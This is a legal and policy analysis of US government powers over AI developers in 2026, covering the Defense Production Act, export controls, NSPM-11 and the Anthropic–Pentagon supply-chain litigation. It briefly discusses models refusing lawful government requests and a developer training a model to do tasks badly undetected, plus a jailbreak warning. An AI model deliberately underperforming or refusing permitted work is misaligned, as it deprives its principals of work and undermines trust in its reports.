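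Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favors the government in this dispute. Developers may have strengthened the government's case, because a company that already sells a government version with looser limits will find it harder to argue that such a version is a new product. But even if the government won on the contract terms, the model would still have its trained refusals.

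To remove those, the government would have to make the company retrain the model, and its case for that is weaker. It could note that the act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. But a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of vast powers claimed under vague statutes, striking down the core of Donald Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground. A developer could also argue that training is a form of editorial choice, so an order to remove limits on surveillance would compel it to express values it rejects. The courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects such choices.

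The closest precedent for a forced redesign is the FBI's dispute with Apple. In February 2016 a federal magistrate in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino. Apple replied that the work would occupy six to ten employees for two to four weeks, and argued that code is speech. The FBI dropped the case in March after an outside party got into the phone, so no higher court ruled on it. In a similar case in New York, another magistrate refused the government's request, finding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

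Both cases concerned the All Writs Act of 1789, which only fills gaps in the courts' other powers. The Defense Production Act expressly lets the government compel companies, so the government would start from a stronger position against an AI developer than it had against Apple. But compliance would be harder to check. The FBI could have tested Apple's work by trying to unlock the phone, whereas nobody outside an AI developer could easily tell whether its engineers had retrained a model as well as they could.

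### The steel seizure case

A president who found the Defense Production Act too narrow might try to act without it. Harry Truman did this in April 1952, when a steel strike threatened weapons production during the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, although no statute authorised it. The act included a procedure for taking property at the time, but the government considered it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no such power, because a president's authority must come from Congress or the Constitution.

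Justice Robert Jackson added the test that courts still use. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. So a president cannot order a developer to hand over its model merely because the country is in danger. *Youngstown* helps a developer less against an order under Title I, because Congress authorised some compulsion there and the argument would be about how much.

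The government did not test any of this on Anthropic. Lawfare reported that by the Friday of the ultimatum, the government had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the supply-chain designation. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) call the threat probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history, which seems too strong because the government never issued the order. But a threat alone can work, because a company facing criminal penalties and an uncertain lawsuit may prefer to settle. Baker notes that a power the government only might have is sometimes enough leverage.

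### Export controls

The government can use export controls to stop a company from serving other customers, but not to make it serve the government. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends software or technology abroad, and sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States can also count as an export.

On 12 June 2026 the department applied these controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the order as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic probably had to withdraw the models from the public because an online service cannot easily tell Americans from foreigners. According to *The Once and Future Fable 5*, more than 100 American institutions had regained access to Mythos by about the end of June, but the public still could not use Fable. Conner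 (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says both models were restored on 1 July.

The government had a plausible reason to worry, because Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, but the way the government acted is harder to defend. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the order apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way to get around a model's refusals), with no formal testing and no agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous. Because the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court, outsiders could not tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to hurt the company.

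A lawsuit would have been slow and difficult. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law usually used to challenge arbitrary agency decisions in court. Anthropic could still have raised constitutional objections, perhaps including the claim that model weights are speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats that claim as unsettled. The controls lasted 19 days. Even in the steel case, which moved very fast, the companies waited three weeks for a judge to block the seizure and 55 days for the Supreme Court to rule.

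Open-weight developers are in a different position because nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

### Thirty days before release

Ten days before the export order, on 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directs the security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and then a framework for voluntary review. Under the framework, a developer may ask whether its unreleased model qualifies as one of the most capable (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, 2026). The government can then review the model for up to 30 days (HSF Kramer, *License to Model*, 2026). The order expressly rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,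 or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump could hardly have created such a requirement, because the order cites no statute that would allow it, and a writer for Just Security expects that courts would quickly block an attempt.

Under the voluntary system, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request but did not want such arrangements to become normal practice. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

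Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, while conceding in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that no single step amounts to licensing. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market, so it had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited release.

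This account fits June and early July well, but it is less certain as a description of a lasting system because it rests on two companies' releases within a month and an inference about OpenAI's motives. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The rules would help settle the matter, but the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued to obtain it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

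Another article in Just Security praises the benchmark but makes the opposite complaint, that the review is not compulsory. A review required by statute might well be easier on developers than the present arrangement, since the statute could give them published criteria and a right of appeal.

### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on 5 June, concerns companies that sell AI to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company is able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system on which missions depend, at least without the government's knowledge and approval. (It is unclear whether approval would excuse only modifications or shutdowns as well.)

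The rule goes well beyond a duty not to sabotage a customer. It covers what a company could do, so a promise never to switch off a model during an operation would not be enough if the company kept the ability to do so. A developer that runs a model on its own servers always has that ability, so literal compliance seems to require a copy on machines that the government controls.

The memorandum does not define "prevent use". Trained refusals and classifiers both prevent some uses, so an agency might cite the rule to demand a model without them. A developer could answer that a refusal built in before delivery and disclosed to the customer is a product feature that gives the company no continuing control. The memorandum also does not mention "all lawful uses" clauses. A developer might comply while keeping a contractual ban on mass surveillance, provided it had no technical means of enforcing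 the ban and its right to end the contract did not count as a power to prevent use.

As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against the policy. They can terminate for default, which treats the company as having broken the contract and may leave it liable for the cost of a replacement, or for convenience, in which case the government normally pays for the work done so far. The instruction extends to subcontractors, so it would cover a developer whose model reaches the military through Palantir. The memorandum does not define "pattern of conduct", but "repeatedly" suggests that one refusal should not be enough.

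An agency head may grant a waiver of up to a year if national security requires it, for instance because an operation depends on the model. The agency head must report the waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The memorandum gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, though they keep any rights they have under their contracts and procurement law. It also gives the government no power over companies that don't sell to it.

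The memorandum's first deadlines fell on 3 September, when an updated directive on autonomous weapons, a policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex were due. Agencies had until 3 October to revise their purchasing procedures. There is little public evidence of how they have carried out the memorandum, and no agency appears to have announced a termination or a waiver under it. The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic is not an example, because it began more than three months earlier on a different legal basis.

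### What Congress has done

Congress has mostly extended the old powers for a few months at a time. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 extended the Defense Production Act to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law then extended it again, but only to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Section-by-Section*. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* says the stopgap law took effect in early September. If Congress does not extend the act again, the main powers in Title I will expire with the rest of it.

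In April a House committee voted 41–0 for H.R. 7688, which would renew the act for five years and narrow Title I. As of August, the bill had no counterpart in the Senate. Under the bill, the president could use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. In Jackson's terms, an order outside those cases would go against the will of Congress. But presidents declare national emergencies easily, and dozens are usually in force, so the change might restrain them less than it seems to. The Congressional Research Service describes no change to Title I that would settle whether a company must accept new terms or retrain a model.

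The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 was still a bill in early December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers still disagreed on some points. The research provisions in the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include a pilot programme to secure AI systems' data and requirements for autonomy in unmanned ships. These provisions cover how the Pentagon builds and protects its systems and do not address what it may demand from developers.

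Members of Congress have also introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress considers both early attempts at rules for the most capable models. It wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily if they disclose the decision and courts can review it. Rozenshtein thinks the threat against Anthropic would never have arisen if Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance. That may be too hopeful, since Congress could have permitted the uses Anthropic wanted to forbid.

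### How voluntary is the supply?

An AI developer can refuse to serve the Pentagon. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government turned to other companies instead of trying to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. As far as outsiders can tell, no AI developer has supplied a model to the Pentagon under a legal order.

How freely a company can refuse the government depends on what it stands to lose. If it loses only the contract it turned down, it has made an ordinary commercial choice, however large the contract, because any customer may buy elsewhere. The company is much less free to refuse if the government can also take away its business with everyone else. The export order showed that the government can do this to a developer's best models almost overnight. Nobody has proved that it did so to punish Anthropic, and Mythos's hacking abilities could explain the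 order without any such motive. But even without knowing the motive, a competitor with a new model awaiting release and customers all over the world can conclude that it should stay on good terms with the government.

A developer has more freedom before it signs a contract than afterwards. If it wants a say over military uses, it has to negotiate for one before signing, because agencies now have instructions to deny it any technical means of enforcing its limits later.

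## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic already limited military uses of its models when its dispute with the Pentagon began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and much else that ordinary customers could not do, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had worked under those two limits for about two years, and had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

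Most of what outsiders know about the quarrel comes from court records. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed them in detail in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and neither side disputed most of the facts.

### From contract talks to a ban

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every limit and accept an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. From 4 December Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, exchanged draft wording in respectful emails. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

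Then an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor that supports the Pentagon, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The records name neither the executive nor the operation, but press reports identified the operation as the American one in Venezuela in January 2026. It is unclear whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the work or thought the work was wrong. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and there is no evidence that the company tried to stop anything. Michael still counted the episode against Anthropic, because he thought the existing contract clearly allowed the use.

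By February newspapers were reporting the dispute. Hegseth made his threats at a meeting on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. At the same meeting, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He did not say the model was unsafe, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

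At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to declare the company a supply-chain risk. He also forbade every contractor, supplier and partner of the military to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

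Michael wrote a four-page memo about the risk afterwards, on Monday, 2 March, and Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes the next day. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### The reasons on each side

Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare on grounds of reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do this work dependably, and that the consequences of a mistake were too serious. The Pentagon should take a developer's view on this seriously, because the developer has tested its model more than anyone else and knows how it fails. But the Pentagon knows more about weapons, and it tests each new Claude model itself before using it. Concerns about reliability therefore support barring today's models from autonomous warfare better than they support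 a permanent ban.

An "all lawful uses" clause protects Americans from surveillance only as well as the law does, and Amodei argued that AI has made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". If an agency may lawfully buy records of where people's phones have been, analysts who must read the records themselves will probably look up only a few suspects. A model could combine the records with other data and compile a file on everybody, and the agency would need no new legal power. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A company can accept the reply that Congress should change the law and still decline to supply the means for this surveillance until it does.

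The Pentagon's main complaint was that such limits gave a supplier a "veto" over military operations. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not the head of a software company. The limits are also imprecise, since somebody has to decide when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer facing incoming missiles would see the call as a delay.

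Amodei replied that the military makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company also had no technical means to veto an operation in progress. Once Claude Gov was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, so the two limits existed only in the contract.

The Pentagon's argument about trust is harder to answer. Anthropic trains values into its models and supplies each new version, and nobody can determine those values by inspecting the weights. A developer that strongly disapproved of a customer's plans could train the next version to do certain tasks badly, and testing might not catch it. But any developer could do this, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. It therefore needed a reason to distrust Anthropic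 in particular. Michael's memo gave four: Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought a role in approving operations, been hostile in the press, and questioned the use of Claude while operations were under way.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the older one, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that enemies could tamper with military computer systems through a global supply chain. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from the agency's information technology more generally. Under both, the official must find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive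 measure is reasonably available.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Where | National security systems | Information technology products and the data on them |
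| Warning to the supplier | None under the statute | Notice and a chance to respond, which an agency may delay if the need is urgent |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

The 2018 act sends all challenges to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic could not bring all its claims before one judge. On 9 March it filed one case there and another in San Francisco.

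The courts disagreed from the start. Lin suspended the orders before her on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The appeals judges weighed a possible financial loss to one company against judicial interference with the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict" (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). But they agreed to hear the case quickly.

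### Judge Lin's ruling

In the final ruling on 27 August, Lin sided with Anthropic on nearly every claim. The first was that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government could then defend itself only by proving that it would have taken the same action anyway.

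Lin found plenty of evidence of motive. In a post on 27 February, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and in his memo Michael treated the company's conduct in the press as increasing the risk. The two limits were long-standing, but Lin noted in her order that nobody in the government had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic until the dispute became public. The government also cited a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal were "safety theater". But the press published the memo on 4 March, and Lin saw no sign that officials knew of it when they made their decision the day before.

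Her inference from the age of the limits is weaker than it looks, because Hegseth's January memo on "any lawful use" terms could also explain why the Pentagon stopped tolerating limits it had accepted for two years. But the memo explains only a decision to stop buying Claude, not why the agency that regulates housing finance had to give Claude up, or why a company that sells boots to the army could no longer use it in its accounts department.

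Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Before the government labels a company a danger and takes away its right to compete for contracts, it must normally tell the company why and let it respond. The exception is an emergency, and Lin found none. A response could have made a difference, because the central fear in Michael's memo was that Anthropic would disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic could have explained at once that it had no access to the deployed model. Michael was still warning of a shutdown in a court declaration of 17 March, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from model updates. Anthropic (2026) says in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive one of the formal determinations of 3 March until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

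Finally, Lin held that Hegseth had no valid finding of risk under the 2010 statute. She read that law as aimed at covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about a contract. An IT supplier, she wrote, does not become a potential adversary by "stubbornly" insisting on particular terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth stated that no milder measure would suffice but gave no sign of having considered any. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote the risk assessment that should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result, then offered Anthropic a deal two days after that. Lin concluded from this timing that the stated reasons were probably a pretext.

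The government did not defend Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute allowed it. Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and dismissed claims against agencies that had taken no final action. But she cancelled the designation under the 2010 law and barred agencies from carrying out the bans, while leaving the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

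Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). This is a fair criticism of how much her ruling covers, because Lin looked mainly for evidence of future sabotage. But it doesn't show that openly reserving control falls under the statute.

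### The D.C. Circuit and the meaning of "manipulate"

Four weeks later, two appeals judges accepted an argument much like Thayer's under the 2018 law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude.

The statutory question depended on the meaning of "or otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that the words cover only deliberate subversion by deceit. The majority accepted the government's broader dictionary meaning, to "move, arrange, operate, or control", whatever the purpose. Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) quotes the dissent's comparison with manipulating a doorknob by turning it. On the majority's reading, the supplier's motive is irrelevant, because restrictions that might stop a product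 from doing what the military needs pose the same danger to an operation whether the company acted from malice or conscience.

The majority could therefore rely on things Anthropic had done openly. The company admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had blocked government users' requests more than once. One case was probably at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, where staff were using the ordinary commercial Claude. According to Lin, Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas operation, apparently the Venezuela episode, and wrote that this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. In Lin's account, the episode consisted of one question from one executive, which Amodei had already cleared up.

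The wording of the law gives the majority some support. Congress could have copied the 2010 text when it wrote the 2018 act, but it chose "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert". It also applied "maliciously" to only one of the listed actions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She accepted that "manipulate" could have either meaning but thought the surrounding text clearly favoured the narrower one. Congress had passed the act in response to the intelligence agencies' concerns, and she could not believe it had a case like this in mind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements about the threat support the narrower meaning.

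Henderson's reading seems better, mainly because the majority's has no obvious limit. Every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and so "controls" how they operate. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the oral argument in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but that is just as true of its replacements. An agency must still find that exclusion is necessary and that nothing milder will work, but this requirement will not restrain it much if courts readily defer to its findings. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the trade association CCIA similarly calls the decision troubling and warns of uncertainty for contractors.

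The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that exclusion was a serious harm, but found that the speech had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning, which relied on the timeline. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract in 2025 even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026. It acted only when Anthropic refused the clause. The majority thought Hegseth's insults mattered little, because his post was plainly about the refusal. Henderson did not reach this question, since she would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone.

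On due process, the majority found that the Pentagon had told Anthropic promptly about the exclusion and then given the company a fair opportunity to contest it. Katsas ended by writing that a heavily restricted model might shut down and ruin an operation, while an unrestricted one might invent targets, and that it is up to the president and the secretary to choose between those risks.

### Where the rulings conflict

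The two courts did not contradict each other on the meaning of either statute, because Lin interpreted a law about adversaries who subvert a system and the D.C. Circuit interpreted one about any person who manipulates a product. They also asked different questions about the risk. Lin asked whether the Pentagon had grounds to think Anthropic would secretly sabotage Claude, while the D.C. Circuit majority asked whether restrictions that everyone knew about might keep Claude from doing what the Pentagon wanted. The restrictions could do that even if the Pentagon had no grounds to suspect sabotage.

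The two courts do contradict each other on retaliation. Hegseth made both designations on 3 March, after the same events and largely on the basis of Michael's memo. Lin found that he was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that he was responding to a refused contract term. Part of the difference comes from the legal tests. Lin made the government prove that it would have acted even without the speech, while the majority made Anthropic prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Lin was also reviewing Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which were not before the D.C. Circuit. Michael complains in his memo about both the contract terms and the publicity, so each court could find support in it. The majority probably has the better explanation of why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, and Lin probably has the better explanation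 of why the government went so much further.

The courts also disagree about whether the Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic afterwards. The 2018 act allows this when the need is urgent, so the majority had a statutory basis that Lin lacked. But the need does not seem urgent, because the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and the official who had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat was trying to sign a contract with it. Lin relied on a decision that the D.C. Circuit itself had issued nine days before hers, in a case brought by Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". In that case, the court required the government to give notice and a chance to reply before applying such a label, unless it could show a particular need for haste.

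Neither ruling cancels the other. A D.C. Circuit decision does not bind a district judge in California, whose rulings are appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In August the government's appeal of Lin's first injunction was on hold in the Ninth Circuit because both sides had agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

### What the designation did in practice

Within days, the orders affected agencies across the government. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible, and the Treasury removed the company's models within a week. More than a hundred business customers wrote to Anthropic in alarm. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the orders together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

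Anthropic avoided most of that because Lin suspended the orders within a month. MeriTalk reported that after the D.C. Circuit's decision in April, the company could not get Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies. The government later cited Anthropic's growing revenue and valuation as evidence that the label had done little harm, and Lin answered that her injunction had been protecting the company.

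The ban remained in force inside the Pentagon. In early March the chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The order also covered defence contractors' work for the department. The deadline fell at the start of September, and the Pentagon nearly met it, with most of its classified work already on other models. Lin's August ruling for Anthropic did not end the ban, because the designation under the 2018 act was still in force and she had never required the Pentagon to use Claude.

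Other parts of the government kept dealing with Anthropic. The company briefed officials on its Mythos model before announcing it in April, and Amodei and the White House discussed working together that month. Even the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos. Lin thought this was inconsistent with really believing that Anthropic was a saboteur. A government might reasonably use a supplier's models to find software flaws while keeping them out of weapons systems, but not if it thought the supplier was likely to sabotage them.

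### Refusing terms after the rulings

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either with the same three judges or as a full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon had skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with Lin's.

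The petition was still pending on 20 November, and the court does not appear to have ruled on it by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the dissent and the disagreement with Lin make a rehearing more likely than usual.

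For now, a developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms breaks no law, and the Pentagon may buy elsewhere. Neither court questioned either point. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can also treat the refusal as part of a national security risk. It can then keep the developer out of its systems even as a subcontractor, which it could not do just by declining to renew a contract. But it has no statutory power to make its contractors stop doing business with the developer altogether, as the government conceded. It is less clear whether a president can ban a company from every civilian agency. Lin blocked Trump's ban because she found it retaliatory and imposed without due process, so a ban without those defects might survive.

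Accepting the clause may not fully protect a developer either. The majority relied partly on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, and the models that replaced Claude are also trained to refuse some requests. NSPM-11's rule against suppliers that could "prevent use" of a system adds to the risk. No court has decided whether an agency could exclude a company that agreed to every lawful use but whose model sometimes refused a lawful request.

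## What do a developer and a military customer owe each other once they have a contract?

On 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, OpenAI said it had reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work. It accepted "all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had refused. It also told the public that its models would not direct autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans, the two uses Anthropic had tried to forbid. Whether these commitments are compatible depends on the contract's wording. Neither side has published the whole contract, but OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses and explains how the company reads them.

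### "All lawful purposes"

The main clause lets the Pentagon use the model for any lawful purpose that fits the department's operational needs and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies of early 2026, so those would still apply to its models if the government later relaxed them. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law on the day of signing.

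Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that American courts would instead read the clause to include later changes in the law. Parties who want to freeze the law normally do so with an explicit clause, mostly in international investment agreements, and OpenAI has not shown one. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), savings banks had agreed to comply with "all applicable statutes", and the Supreme Court held that this included statutes passed later. Howard and Versweyveld also quote Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who says the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it wants.

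They are probably right about the contract's wording, but the cases they cite don't show that the government couldn't have agreed to a fixed limit. In those cases, which go back to 1877, courts held that a government cannot sign away its power to make laws. A promise not to use one company's product in a certain way doesn't sign away that power. Even if Congress permitted every kind of autonomous weapon, the Pentagon could still be bound by a promise not to run them on OpenAI's models. And in *Winstar*, the Court held the government liable for breaking its promises to the banks. So OpenAI could have asked for a fixed limit, though it doesn't seem to have got one in the text it published.

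### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

The weapons clause bars the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No US statute bans such weapons, so how much the clause forbids depends on Pentagon policy, mainly Directive 3000.09. The contract cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing AI before deployment.

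Under the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. It counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and rank possible targets.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, made this point about the 2012 version and noted that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 version doesn't contain the phrase either, but it requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten guest post by anonymous readers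 who consulted a national security lawyer, objects that the Pentagon itself decides what is appropriate.

Another problem for OpenAI is that the directive never uses the words "human control". A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that the weapons clause forbids nothing the directive allows. OpenAI could reply that both sides obviously meant human judgment, and a court might agree. Even then, the clause would forbid only what the Pentagon already forbids itself.

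What the directive does impose is a procedure. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before they reach the field. The officials check, among other things, that:

- the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator;
- the design takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets;
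- the tests include enemies who adapt and take countermeasures;
- lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend ships, vehicles and bases by shooting at incoming objects. The deputy secretary can also waive it for urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons or to the CIA, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the rest of the directive, because nine months after the 2023 revision it was still keeping quiet about its reviews, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

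NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and requires a review every year after that. No updated version appears to be public as of early December, though the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it. Meanwhile, it is building an organisation to use such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for drones and robots is to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

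If Howard and Versweyveld are right about how courts read such clauses, a looser directive would loosen OpenAI's contract on the same day, without OpenAI's agreement. The testing requirement might stay in force because its reference to the directive is dated. Howard and Versweyveld think that sentence merely describes the directive, but it uses the word "must", and OpenAI could argue that this makes the 2023 tests a term of the contract. That argument would not cover the condition about human control in the previous sentence, which has no date.

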